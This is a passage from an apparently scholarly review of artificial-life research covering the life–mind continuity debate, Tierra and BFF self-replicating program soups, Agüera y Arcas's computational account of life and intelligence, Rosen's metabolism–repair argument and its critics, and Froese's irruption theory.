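Oest describes how Fred Keijzer later separated cognition from mind, because he thought "mind" brings in debates about free will and rationality that a science of cognition does not need. Keijzer proposed the term "cobolism" for the way living things use structures, processes and outside events to support their metabolism. He offered it as the domain in which to look for cognition, not as a definition of it. This keeps a connection between life and cognition but makes it provisional, since researchers can redraw the domain if their findings require it. It also gives ALife little guidance. Lyon and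 Keijzer say it is beside the point whether engineers can build a machine with these abilities, but that question is central to ALife.

### Whether support declined

Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues say that the continuity thesis "has recently lost support", openly in cognitive science and "by omission" in ALife. A year earlier, Oest wrote that the thesis had gained influence and support, citing enactivism, the free energy principle, basal cognition and parts of ecological psychology.

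They can disagree so completely because they are counting different claims. Oest separates three aspects of continuity. The extensional aspect concerns which things are alive, which have minds and how far the two groups overlap. The categorical aspect concerns whether the properties that make something alive are part of what makes something a mind. The systematic aspect concerns where continuity is supposed to hold, such as in a whole system or in processes within it, and over what timescale. He bases his classification on the first two.

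Oest also finds that people confuse claims about the world with claims about how to explain it. Andy Clark had written that strong continuity would be true if the concepts needed to understand how life is organized were also central to a science of mind. But life and mind could share concepts without meeting Godfrey-Smith's definition, which requires mind to be an enriched form of life. The spread of the free energy principle counts as growing support by Clark's standard, while the attacks from radical enactivists and from Villalobos count as a loss by Thompson's. *From Autopoiesis to Symbiotic Entanglement* (2026), a talk at a philosophy conference, shows that the criticism continues. Its abstract reports complaints that enactivism relies on speculation or dated experiments, and adds that enactivism has yet to take full account of research on the microbes that live in and on other organisms.

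The statement about ALife is harder to check, because Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues give no figures and an omission is hard to document. The abstract of the longer version, which Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands published in 2026, does not repeat the statement. *The past, present, and future of artificial life* (Aguilar, Santamaría-Bonfil and colleagues, 2014) comes closest to a count. It sorted the papers in the journal *Artificial Life* since 1993 into themes, and adaptation was the most common. Autonomy was another theme, but a paper on autonomy need not take any position on minds, and some of the peaks in paper numbers only reflect special issues. *Cities as they could be* (2020) reported finding no earlier large-scale map of the ALife literature. Bersini (2018) studied a different question, how citations pass from landmark papers to their successors.

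The tentative schedule of Artificial Life 2026, held in Waterloo, Ontario, in August, gives a rough idea of the field's current interests. It lists 97 talks and 38 posters. None of their titles contains "enactive", "enactivism" or "life–mind continuity". One contains "autopoiesis", one mentions Varela and one mentions structural coupling, Maturana and Varela's term for the way a system and its surroundings shape each other's changes. Thirteen mention cellular automata. None of the six announced keynotes is about autopoiesis or enactivism (ALIFE 2026, 2026).

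The same conference had a workshop on autopoiesis, with "Life(-like) & Mind(-like) Interactions" in its title, and a tutorial by Juan-Carlos Letelier and Jorge Soto-Andrade of the University of Chile. The tutorial's description, ALIFE 2026's *Autopoiesis and Structural Coupling* (2026), makes a continuity claim without calling it one. It describes autopoiesis as "above all" a theory of biological cognition, then argues that living systems are fundamentally characterized by structural coupling, through which an organism constructs its own world.

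Earlier programmes are similar. Eran Agmon, Egbert and Virgo reported on a conference workshop about the biological foundations of enactivism (dblp, *Artificial Life, Volume 24*, 2018). In 2022 Baltieri and colleagues, all ALife researchers, listed the mind–life continuity thesis among the ideas that tie the study of agents to cognition. Even in Kyoto in 2025, where Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues presented their statement, the listed talks included one on autopoiesis, life and death (ALIFE 2025 workshop page, 2025) and another on how the boundaries of viability become fuzzy (OIST, *ECSU*, 2025).

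So ALife has not dropped autopoiesis. Its researchers seldom put the continuity thesis in a title, but titles are a poor guide to whether papers rely on it. The 2026 talk on how a protocell seeks viability clearly belongs to the tradition of Di Paolo and Egbert but uses none of its slogans. Researchers may also leave a thesis unstated because they take it for granted. To show a decline, someone would have to read the papers and compare the share that rely on the thesis now with the share that did in the 1990s. Nobody has published such a comparison, so "by omission" is only a plausible impression from two people who know the field well and their co-author.

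### Whether enactivism is the field's parent

ALife took shape before enactivism, although Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues also call enactivism the field's "theoretical mother branch". Dorin and Stepney (2024), in *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?*, write that the field coalesced after Langton's 1987 workshop, which drew together work from the 1950s to the 1980s. Varela, Thompson and Rosch did not set out enactivism until 1991. Von Neumann's automaton is older than both the workshop and enactivism, and Langton's argument from logical form does not draw on enactivism and conflicts with much of it.

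One could mean autopoiesis, which dates from the early 1970s and later became part of enactivism. Aguilar and colleagues say that ALife has been closely associated with autopoiesis from the beginning, and they count the 1974 program among the first examples of ALife. Letelier, who had studied in Maturana and Varela's laboratory, attended the 1987 meeting. But Aguilar and colleagues trace both ALife and autopoiesis to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that began in the 1940s, so on their account neither came from the other. The case for enactivism as a source of ALife's European branch is stronger, since Varela helped organize that branch's first conference in the same year that *The Embodied Mind* appeared.

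## Self-replicating programs as evidence that life is computation (1990–2026)

Supporters of strong ALife collected programs that copy themselves as evidence that life is computation. The best-known early ones descended from a program that a biologist had written by hand, while later ones arose from random code.

### Tierra

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray counts a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, which can produce things its designer neither built in nor foresaw. His definition leaves out metabolism, which Farmer and Belin include in their list of the properties of life. In 1990 he tried to create such life in Tierra, a virtual computer whose programs compete for processor time and memory. He treated processor time as the programs' energy and memory as their raw material.

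In most machine languages, almost any random change ruins a program, so evolution has little to work with. Ray therefore designed a more forgiving language with only 32 instructions. Its programs find places in memory by searching for a matching pattern, much as one molecule fits another, so they do not need numbered addresses that a mutation could corrupt. He then wrote a single program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor", which works as follows:

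1. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one position from the other to get its own length.
2. It obtains a block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It divides, which gives the copy a processor of its own, and then starts on another copy.

Other programs could read and run the code in a program's block but could not write over it. Ray compared this protection to a semi-permeable membrane. When the memory was about 80 percent full, a "reaper" began killing programs, mostly old ones and those that made many errors. Random changes to the code served as mutations.

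Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. In one case that Ray traced, a single altered bit turned the pattern marking the ancestor's copying routine into the pattern marking the end of the whole program. The mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced a daughter of that length, which lacked the copying routine. The daughter could not reproduce alone, but when it searched for the routine, it found one in a neighbour and ran that.

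Programs of 79 instructions then evolved some resistance, but a parasite of 51 instructions overcame it. "Hyper-parasites" captured parasites' processors and used them to copy themselves. After the parasites had died out, programs evolved that could reproduce only next to others like them, and cheats of 27 instructions invaded these groups. In a longer run, one program evolved a technique that programmers call unrolling the loop. It copied three instructions instead of one on each pass through its copying loop, so it spent less time on overhead.

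Packard and Beer had used selection programs that scored each candidate, but Ray rewarded neither parasitism nor resistance. Tierra is therefore good evidence that natural selection can work in software and produce an ecology that nobody designed. It is not evidence about how life begins, because Ray supplied the first replicator, as well as the mechanisms of birth and death and the protected boundary. Ray himself compared the experiment with the Cambrian explosion, when animals rapidly diversified, and not with the origin of life.

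### Replicators that nobody wrote

Other researchers started without an ancestor. In *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017) describe a system called Amoeba in which some instructions first become more common than others. Short sequences then spread through the memory, and some of these finally combine into a replicator.

The experiment that attracted most attention came from Agüera y Arcas and seven colleagues, in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a "soup" with 2<sup>17</sup>, or 131,072, programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programs were in BFF, a very small language in which only a few of the 256 possible byte values are instructions and the rest do nothing. The instructions can move two heads along the string, change a byte or copy one from one head's position to the other's. Since the heads move along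 the program itself, a program can rewrite its own code as it runs. The experiment repeats three steps:

1. The system picks two programs at random and joins them end to end, making a string of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the whole string as one program, up to a maximum number of steps.
3. It cuts the string in the middle and returns both halves to the soup.

Nothing scores the programs, and most interactions do very little. But if the first program contains a loop that copies its bytes over the second, two copies go back into the soup. Each can then overwrite another partner, so their number can grow very quickly. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected a takeover by compressing the soup like a computer file, because thousands of near-identical programs compress far more than random bytes, which hardly compress at all.

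Replicators took over in 40 percent of runs within about 16,000 epochs, or rounds of interaction. To check whether the random starting programs had included a replicator by luck, the researchers did 1,000 short runs. Replicators took over in only three of them, compared with 22 percent when the researchers put a working replicator into the soup at the start, so lucky starts must have been rare. Takeovers also happened in about half the runs without random mutation, so programs can supply all the variation needed by rewriting themselves and one another.

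Replicators also arose in the language Forth and in the instruction set of the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. None arose in SUBLEQ, whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is not positive. SUBLEQ can express any computation, and a replicator is possible in it, so being able to compute anything is evidently not enough to make replicators likely. Unlike BFF and the Z80, SUBLEQ has no instruction for copying, so its programs have to build copying out of subtractions.

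### What the interactions contribute

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attributed the replicators to interaction and self-modification. Agüera y Arcas later went further in a lecture. According to its abstract, Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), digital life evolves mainly through symbiogenesis, in which small replicating things merge into larger ones, rather than through random mutation and selection. The biologist Lynn Margulis had made symbiogenesis central to her account of how complex cells evolved.

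Agüera y Arcas and his team weakened this explanation themselves in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They credit the physicist Vassilis Papadopoulos with pointing out how quickly replicators turn up by chance alone. To test this, they needed to recognize a replicator before it spread. Their detector runs a program with random partners through five successive rounds of copying, repeats this several times, and counts the program as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survive.

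They then compared the interacting soup with programs that never met. In the simplest comparison, a computer generated new random programs until one passed the test, with different rules for choosing the bytes:

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator | Compared with the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5,000,000 | |
| All byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 | Almost 6 times as many |
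| Byte frequencies taken from soups close to takeover | 1,700,000 | About a third |
| Each byte has an even chance of being an instruction | 450,000 | About an eleventh |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | About one fifty-third |

Starting the two heads exactly 64 bytes apart helps because each program is 64 bytes long. The heads are then at the same position in the two programs, so the copy lines up with the original.

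Generating a whole new program changes far more bytes than an interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried mutating existing programs. In the soup, a typical interaction before a takeover changes 1 to 2 percent of bytes. At a mutation rate of 1 percent, programs with equally likely byte values needed 440 million tests, 88 times as many as the soup, and those with the soup's byte frequencies needed 19 million. Only the two hand-picked distributions needed fewer tests than the soup, at 4.1 million and 990,000.

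This comparison favors the original explanation more than the first one did. Starting from completely random bytes, the soup finds a replicator much faster than equally mild random mutation does, so the interactions help the search. But a researcher can match that speed just by making instructions more common, without knowing what a replicator looks like. Knierim and colleagues reasonably conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful search method.

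They also tested whether replicators have to be built up in stages. They traced which copied strings had been joined to make longer ones and cancelled any interaction that would join strings beyond a set number of levels. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits, but they could not take over. Forty percent of runs produced a replicator within 50 million epochs even when the limits prevented all copying, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting 1.

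Papadopoulos reached a similar result with Barbora Hudcová and František Dušek. The ALIFE 2026 schedule lists their paper as *Replicator Discovery Is Faster Without Population Coupling in a Self-Modifying Program Soup*, where "population coupling" means interaction between the programs.

The original explanation conflated the first appearance of a replicator with its spread. A replicator needs interaction to spread, because a program that never meets another has nothing to overwrite, but it can first appear without interaction or symbiogenesis. Knierim and colleagues still believe that recombination is powerful in biology, but they no longer consider BFF's interactions an effective model of it.

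The basic finding, that replicators can arise without a designer, still holds and is now easier to understand. In the main version of BFF that Knierim and colleagues used, a minimal copying routine is only four bytes long, so it is not very surprising that chance produces one. The routine's short length also makes it harder to draw conclusions about the origin of life on Earth, because nobody knows how long the simplest chemical replicator was or how often chance would have produced one.

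### Life and intelligence as computation

Agüera y Arcas made the experiments part of a much larger argument in *What Is Intelligence?*, a book published in 2025. He holds that prediction is fundamental to life as well as to brains. The argument is easiest to follow in an interview, Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, and runs roughly as follows:

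1. To reproduce and pass on changes, a thing needs what von Neumann's automaton has, a coded description, a constructor and a copier. Anything with these parts is a general-purpose computer.
2. Organisms have these parts. Ribosomes follow the genetic instructions and the enzyme DNA polymerase copies them, so organisms are computers.
3. Replicators arise without a designer where there is computation and random noise, so life does not depend on the details of Earth's biology.
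4. A replicator that lives among other replicators will do better if it can predict what they will do and what it will do itself.
5. Selection therefore favours prediction. Intelligence is the ability to model, predict and influence one's own future, so it comes with life.

He means this literally. *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (Harvard Gazette, 2025), which reported on the book, quoted him denying that "computer" is a metaphor for the brain. He calls life a "self-modifying computational phase of matter" and told Cashin-Garbutt that he was not sure life and intelligence were different. This view comes close to combining strong ALife with Stewart's equation of life and cognition, although Stewart's equation came from a tradition that opposed computational theories of mind.

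Agüera y Arcas describes the first step as a mathematical proof by von Neumann. But von Neumann did not prove that reproduction requires these parts, and the soup experiments provide a counterexample. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) found that the first successful replicators in their Z80 soups were long chains of paired instructions, each pair copying two bytes. These programs have no loop and no room for anything else. They are not general-purpose computers, although they run on one.

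He states the claim more carefully in Antikythera's *Survival*, an online chapter of the book, where he writes that open-ended evolution, rather than replication alone, requires von Neumann's kind of constructor. The chains of copying instructions do not refute this version, but von Neumann did not prove it either.

The third step is limited for a different reason: a soup that contains only programs can produce only programs, so every replicator in it was bound to be computational. The experiments show that computation can produce replication and natural selection, but they cannot show that chemistry produces them in the same way.

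### Parts, boundaries and energy

People can accept that the soups contain real replicators and still deny that anything in them is alive. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) objects that such programs copy the description of an organism but not the means of producing one, because the system's "laws of physics" do the producing. In von Neumann's terms, the programs have a copier but no constructor. A yeast cell has to make the ribosomes and enzymes that read and copy its DNA, whereas a BFF program is given the interpreter that runs it and the instruction that copies a byte. It is also given the string its code is written on, since the number of strings never changes and a replicator spreads by overwriting existing ones.

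A replicator does not produce its own boundary either. The system cuts every pair after the 64th byte, whatever the programs do, so the boundary cannot break down and needs no repair. By Maturana and Varela's standard, the replicators are therefore not autopoietic.

Agüera y Arcas can reply that no organism makes its own physics. He told Cashin-Garbutt that a system that can compute is, in that respect, no different from a universe whose laws allow computation. This is a good answer to the demand that a program supply its own laws, but it doesn't address the complaint that BFF's laws provide abilities that cells have to build for themselves. Cells need elaborate machinery to copy a long molecule accurately, whereas a BFF program copies a byte perfectly with one instruction.

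On boundaries, he replies that the real world is much harsher than a computer's grid. Antikythera's text says that a computational system needs a protective boundary to survive there, but that the boundary cannot be complete, because the system must take in energy to compute and matter to build. On this view, a replicating computer needs membranes and metabolism in a difficult environment, but they are not part of what makes it alive. If he is right, replicators in a harsh enough soup should evolve their own boundaries. Tierra and the BFF soups do not test this, because both provide boundaries from the start.

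Energy raises the same problem. A program in the BFF soup receives processing steps without having to do anything to obtain them. Tierra's programs compete for processor time, but nothing happens to a program's code if it gets none. Ray's reaper even left the code of dead programs in memory. A starved cell, however, falls apart, and many biologists would say that living consists mostly of preventing this.

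The disagreement is about how much of life reproduction explains. The publisher of Agüera y Arcas's *What Is Life?* describes it as showing how "self-reproduction, hence life, is inherently computational". This inference holds only if self-reproduction is what makes a thing alive, and the mule, which is alive but sterile, suggests that it isn't. Agüera y Arcas can reply that the mule inherits its machinery from ancestors that did reproduce, but this explains how mules came to exist, not what distinguishes a live mule from a dead one.

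### From copying to predicting

Cognition enters the argument only at the fourth step, the claim that replicators benefit from prediction. This is a claim about what selection would later favour, and Agüera y Arcas does not derive it from the 2024 experiment, in which a successful program needed only to copy itself. The claim is plausible for animals that hunt or hide from one another. But many simple replicators might do better by copying faster or surviving more damage, and prediction takes time and space that a program could use for copying.

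He has a second argument for the same conclusion. Harvard Law School's *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), a talk announcement, says that computational entities in a symbiotic relationship "must model each other", and that merging makes them better at it. Ray's hyper-parasites show why "must" is too strong. They exploited parasites very effectively, but only because their code happened to redirect a parasite's processor, and selection preserved code that did this. Code can fit another program's behaviour in this way without modelling it. If such a fit counts as modelling, the word no longer implies anything cognitive.

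Cicala and colleagues came closer to testing whether replicators acquire other abilities. They divided 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each among 32 grids. Each grid's programs had a different polynomial to compute, such as a quadratic. In every epoch the system gave each program several inputs and checked its answers. A program that answered correctly was always selected for an interaction, unless the experimenters added a penalty for running time, while one that failed had a 30 percent chance of being selected. Solving the problem did not copy the program, so a lineage also needed code for replication.

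Over a million epochs, the same programs evolved to both copy themselves and solve arithmetic problems. The early replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, so the population could solve fewer problems as they spread. Problem solving recovered only when a more compact replicator took over. It used a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left most of the program free for arithmetic. Compact replicators also took over when there were no problems to solve, because they withstood mutations better, but they did so sooner when programs were rewarded for solving problems.

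When the experimenters penalized programs for using many steps on a problem, some programs evolved to distinguish a test from an interaction and to run different code in each. This simple way of adjusting behaviour to circumstances arose without anyone writing the code for it. Populations that faced one difficult polynomial in isolation consistently failed, even when the experimenters rewarded partial progress, but populations linked by occasional interactions between grids could build on solutions to easier problems.

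These results show that replicators can evolve to solve problems if solving them brings an advantage. Cicala and colleagues chose the problems and rewarded programs for solving them, so the results do not show that replication alone leads to problem-solving. In a soup without that reward, computing a polynomial would not help a program replicate.

Agüera y Arcas could avoid relying on the fourth step by treating intelligence as a matter of degree. Poggio Lab's introduction to an interview with him describes intelligence as prediction, continuous from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI. Even the simplest self-replicator would then be slightly intelligent, and evolution would only have to increase that intelligence. But this makes the connection between life and intelligence true largely by definition. It is also open to Wheeler's objection to calling bacteria cognitive, which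 is that doing so hides the problem of how minds arose.

A better test would be a soup in which prediction is useful only because of what other programs do. Tierra was close to this, since Ray set no problems and a program's surroundings consisted largely of other programs. Its parasites, hyper-parasites and cheats all depended on their neighbours' code, but their responses to it were fixed. Ray singled out the unrolled loop as an intricate adaptation, but it made a program copy itself faster without helping it anticipate its neighbours.

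## Whether organisms do anything that computation cannot describe (1991–2026)

If life is literally computation, as Agüera y Arcas holds, then a Turing machine can in principle compute everything an organism does. The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen thought he had proved that it cannot. His book *Life Itself* (1991) builds on an abstract model of the cell he first published in 1958. If his proof is sound, the physical Church–Turing thesis fails for organisms, and no program can completely simulate a living thing, let alone be one.

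### Rosen's metabolism–repair systems

Rosen revived two of Aristotle's kinds of cause. Mossio, Longo and Stewart explain them with a function in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (2009). If *b* = *f*(*a*), the question "why *b*?" can be answered with *a*, the material cause, or with *f*, the efficient cause. In a bakery, dough is the material cause of a loaf and the oven is an efficient cause. The bakery does not make its own oven, but a yeast cell makes its own enzymes, which are roughly the efficient causes of its chemical reactions.

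Rosen described this with three maps:

- Metabolism: *B* = *f*(*A*). The cell's enzymes and other machinery, *f*, turn raw materials, *A*, into products, *B*.
- Repair: *f* = Φ(*B*). The machinery wears out, so a process Φ makes more of it from the products.
- Replication: Φ = *B*(*f*). The repair process needs renewing too, and here the products act on the machinery to renew it.

Rosen's "replication" means the production of Φ, not of offspring. He introduced it to stop a regress in which Φ needs a maker, that maker needs another, and so on. He gave the job of making Φ to *B*, which the cell already produces. *B* can do this when exactly one possible Φ would turn this *B* into this *f*. *B* and *f* then determine Φ, and *B* serves as the function from *f* to Φ.

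A loop of ordinary arithmetic has the same form. Metabolism multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. Repair multiplies the 6 by ½ to get 3, the number metabolism multiplies by. Replication divides that 3 by the 6 to get ½, the number repair multiplies by. Every number in the loop except the original 2 is the result of another step.

Rosen called this property closure to efficient causation and took it to define life. It resembles autopoiesis but does not explicitly require a boundary. According to *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010), the property means in biochemical terms that an organism must generate its own catalysts, which nobody disputes. Rosen's inferences from it are controversial.

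### The proof and its weak point

Rosen called a system a mechanism if a computer can simulate every model of it. In *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (*Artificial Life*, 2006), Chu and Ho had to supply several definitions that his book only hints at. On their reading, a finite list of states describes a mechanism completely, so its state at one moment determines its later behavior, at least statistically. They also say that a mechanism can be taken apart and the whole recovered by adding up the parts. Rosen also assumed that every function of a machine belongs to an identifiable part, which Chu and Ho call the localization hypothesis.

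His proof uses a variant of the loop in which *f* has two jobs, making *B* from *A* and making Φ from *B*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the loop is a mechanism. Each of *f*'s jobs then has its own part, *f*<sub>1</sub> for making *B* and *f*<sub>2</sub> for making Φ.
2. Since the loop is closed, Φ must make both *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>. Φ now has two jobs, so it must also consist of two parts.
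3. Something must make both parts of Φ. Either one of them goes unmade, and the loop is not closed, or *f*<sub>2</sub> has to split in turn.
4. The splitting never ends, and a finite list of states cannot describe an endless series of parts. The loop is therefore not a mechanism.

Cells avoid this regress because one part can do several jobs. Ribosomes, for example, make both metabolic enzymes and the proteins in new ribosomes. The proof works only if the parts of a machine cannot do several jobs in the same way.

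Chu and Ho argue that machines can violate Rosen's localization hypothesis. They imagine a machine that runs in one half of a cellular automaton while every cell in the other half is blank. A cell in the working half helps carry out the machine's function, but the same cell does nothing if the machine runs in the other half. A cell's function therefore depends on the rest of the grid, and examining cells one at a time cannot reveal it. If machines do not have to satisfy the hypothesis, Rosen has not shown that organisms differ from them. Requiring machines to satisfy it would exclude even the simplest machine in his book.

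Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton is a plainer example. In Pesavento's version, the same arm builds the offspring's body and writes the copy of the tape. A list of cell states describes this machine completely, even though the arm does two jobs.

The mathematician A. H. Louie, a former student of Rosen's, declared the rebuttal "null and void". In *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines*, Chu and Ho (2007) answer three objections from him, none of which defends the localization hypothesis. Louie said they had drawn the loop wrongly. They reply that their diagram matches one in *Life Itself* and that their argument does not use the diagram's details. He also said they had misdefined mechanisms, because Rosen held only that every mechanism is the sum of its parts, not the converse. They reply, correctly, that their argument needs only the claim Rosen accepted. Finally, Louie objected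 that a proved theorem cannot have a counterexample, but this assumes that the proof is sound, which is the point in dispute.

Louie usefully pointed out that Rosen had said life is not computable, not that artificial life is impossible. Chu and Ho agree that Rosen's theorem would probably not affect wet ALife. Even if Rosen was right, chemists could still make living things, though programmers could not.

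### The loop as a program

Mossio and colleagues, who include the John Stewart who had once equated life with cognition, went further and wrote Rosen's loop as a program. They used the lambda calculus, Church's model of computation, in which any expression can serve as a function, an input or an output. If *xy* means "*x* applied to *y*", the three maps become:

*fA* = *B*  Φ*B* = *f*  *Bf* = Φ

Substituting for Φ and *B* leaves one equation for *f* alone:

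*f* = ((*fA*)*f*)(*fA*)

Let *G* be the function that turns any *x* into ((*xA*)*x*)(*xA*). The equation then becomes *f* = *Gf*, so *f* must be a fixed point of *G*, meaning that *G* leaves it unchanged. The lambda calculus has an operator, *Y*, that produces a fixed point for any expression, because *YG* = *G*(*YG*). Setting *f* = *YG* therefore solves the equation, and *B* and Φ follow from *f* and *A*. The same method solves the variant of the loop in Rosen's proof. The infinite regress becomes a finite program that keeps calling itself, which is routine in programming.

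This solution is computable, but it shows less than it might seem to, because nothing like metabolism happens in it. To find out what *f* does to *A*, a computer replaces *f* with the right-hand side of its equation. The first thing to evaluate there is *f* again, so the computer keeps making the same replacement and never reaches a result. The loop of 2, 3, 6 and ½ does give an answer at every step, and a pocket calculator can work through it. Together, the two examples make it very hard to maintain that closure by itself makes a system impossible to compute.

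Rosen's defenders replied that his loop is "impredicative" and so not computable. An impredicative definition picks something out by referring to a collection that includes it, as "the tallest player in the team" does. Mossio and colleagues answered that the loop is circular in a different way, since its parts define one another without referring to any such collection. They added that some impredicative systems are computable anyway, such as System F, a logical system that has served as a basis for programming languages.

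They agree with Rosen, however, that life is not computable in one strict sense. Rosen distinguished simulating a system from modelling it strictly, which requires the model to have efficient causes arranged like those of the original. The only efficient cause in a Turing machine is its reading head, and no program makes the head that runs it. Critics of the program soups make a similar point when they say that a BFF program does not produce its own interpreter. Rosen's theorem therefore still gives a reason to doubt that a program can realize life, but it does not prove that a program cannot simulate life.

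In 2003 Letelier and two colleagues relied on Rosen's proof to argue that autopoietic systems, as a kind of metabolism–repair system, are not computable. If so, neither the 1974 model nor any of its successors could have simulated autopoiesis. Because the proof fails, so does their argument. Some enactivists have relied on the proof too, but *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science* (Korbak, 2023) points out that they cannot accept its assumption that a living system can be modelled without regard to time or material.

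### Whether consistent behaviour must be computable

The failure of Rosen's proof does not show that organisms are computable. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands set out an argument that they are, which has these steps:

1. An organism survives only if it responds consistently to its circumstances. If its responses were arbitrary, it would soon fall apart.
2. To respond consistently is to change in the same way whenever the organism and its surroundings are in the same states. This takes a mechanism.
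3. An algorithm is a formal description of a mechanism.
4. Whatever keeps organisms alive and behaving intelligently is therefore computable, and anything non-algorithmic would be unsuitable for the purpose.

The first step is true only in a loose sense. *E. coli* tumbles at random, so the same bacterium in the same place may set off in a different direction each time. A program can give the probability of each direction, which is enough for a statistical description, but it cannot predict which direction the bacterium will take.

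The third step has a more serious gap. A consistent response is a function, in that each situation has one outcome, but a function can be well defined without being computable. For example, an imaginary creature might hear a series of clicks. At the *n*th click it turns left if the *n*th program on a fixed list of all programs eventually stops, and right if that program runs for ever. It always does the same thing at the same click, but no Turing machine can predict all its turns, because none can decide in every case whether a program will stop. Many functions are uncomputable, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers, and Georg Cantor's work on infinity implies that there are more functions than that.

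The best reply is that real organisms are finite. If an organism has a limited number of distinguishable states and can meet a limited number of distinguishable situations, someone could in principle list all its responses, and a Turing machine could look them up. This may well be right. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands note that every proof of undecidability in physics relies on something infinite, such as unlimited precision, and that nobody has shown that nature contains anything infinite. But on this reply, organisms are computable because they are finite, not because they are consistent. The reply also makes computability a weak claim, since a table of every possible response explains nothing. Von Neumann had warned McCulloch that a network equivalent to the brain might not fit into the universe, and the table might not fit either.

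### A small exception for agency

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands argue that life depends on computable mechanisms, and then propose looking for something in organisms that is not computable. Their main reason is agency, an organism's capacity to determine some of its own behaviour. In 1936 Turing distinguished automatic machines, whose tables fix every move, from choice machines, which stop at certain points until an outside operator decides how they continue. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands regard an autopoietic system as an automatic machine made of organic parts. Its behaviour can be directed towards goals, as a droplet's can, but nothing in it ever makes a decision. They write that if every cognitive process is computable, then "our experience of agency must be false".

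They do not think more elaborate mechanisms would help. Some researchers trace agency to the brain's ability to model several possible futures, but the brain is itself a mechanism. They suggest the remaining possibility is that some organisms exploit a physical process that no algorithm describes. Its influence would have to be tiny, because a large disturbance would destroy the consistency that keeps the organism alive. They assume that radioactive decay is such a process, since no algorithm can predict when an atom will decay. They present this as a conjecture. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues predicted in their earlier conference paper that ALife would eventually have to look for ways to "escape" from Turing-like models instead of building more of them.

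The worry about agency is a worry about determinism, which a non-computable process does not necessarily remove. The creature that turns according to which programs stop is not computable, but its past determines each turn, so it has no more choice than a clock. A random process leaves the future open, but if the decay of an atom made a bacterium turn left, the bacterium would not have decided to turn. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands would need a process that is neither determined in advance nor merely random, and being non-computable does not ensure either condition. Many philosophers would also reject their premise that determinism rules out agency, because they hold that people act as agents when they act for their own reasons, even if those reasons have causes.

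### Circuits that nobody could model

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands also point to electronic circuits designed by artificial evolution. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* described the first use of evolution to configure a reconfigurable chip directly. The evolutionary program scored each candidate by its performance on the real chip rather than in simulation, so evolution could use any physical property the chip had.

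Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, including Thompson and Husbands, applied the method to individual transistors in *Evolved transistor array robot controllers* (2020). Evolution determined each transistor's width and length and its connections to the others and to a robot. The resulting circuits guided a real robot by sight, in one task to a target hidden from most of the area around it. The group also evolved circuits that recognized spoken commands.

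The robot controllers depended on stray electrical effects specific to the chip they had evolved on. They worked noticeably worse on another chip, or even on another part of the same chip. The researchers worked out simplified circuits and algorithms that should have been equivalent, but these did not produce the same behaviour. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands suspect that the relevant details may go down to the level of molecules, and they find it hard to imagine how anyone could abstract them from the material and show them to be computable. They make a similar point about networks of living neurons grown on electrodes. These networks can copy information and pass it on, which is a computable task, but it is far from obvious that the noisy mechanism they use to do it is computable.

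None of this is evidence that the circuits do anything non-computable. A simplified model can fail because it leaves out something that matters, and a model with more of the physics might succeed. No experiment on a circuit's behaviour could settle the question alone, because an experiment produces a finite record, and some algorithm can reproduce any given finite record. Showing that a physical process is not computable would require a well-supported theory that implies it, and the ordinary physics of transistors does not. An earlier paper by Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, called simulation "problematic" for evolving hardware, but listed this among practical issues such as noise and faulty parts.

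The circuits are better evidence against Langton's claim that an organism's logical form can be separated from its material. They lose some of their ability when moved to another piece of silicon of the same design, so their behavior depends on more than their wiring diagram. If organisms exploit their materials as thoroughly, a program that copies their organization may leave out much of what they do. Life would then be harder to realize in other materials, though not impossible to compute.

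### Irruption theory

In 2023 Froese, who had defended life–mind continuity with Kirchhoff, proposed a more specific gap in physical mechanisms. He wanted to explain how a motive can affect behaviour as a motive, not just as another name for a brain state. He thinks that when a hungry person reaches for bread, the hunger itself makes a difference that nobody can find by studying the body alone. He concluded that the body's physical states do not fully determine what the person does. He called the points where motives make a difference "irruptions", because they look like unexplained changes to someone who measures only the body.

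Irruption theory implies that brain activity should be less predictable when a person is more involved in an action. Froese cites evidence that neural entropy, a measure of unpredictability, is higher during action, thought and consciousness. He also draws on ALife models in which bursts of arbitrary change help a network organize itself, so irruptions need not disrupt useful behaviour.

The evidence does not favour his theory over ordinary neuroscience, because both lead us to expect more varied activity in a brain that is doing more. The theory also has an internal difficulty. If irruptions are arbitrary with respect to the motive, they do not explain why hunger makes a person reach for bread and not for a hammer. If irruptions tend to favour the bread, motives have a regular effect on the brain, and scientists could look for a law that describes it. Such a law might well be computable.

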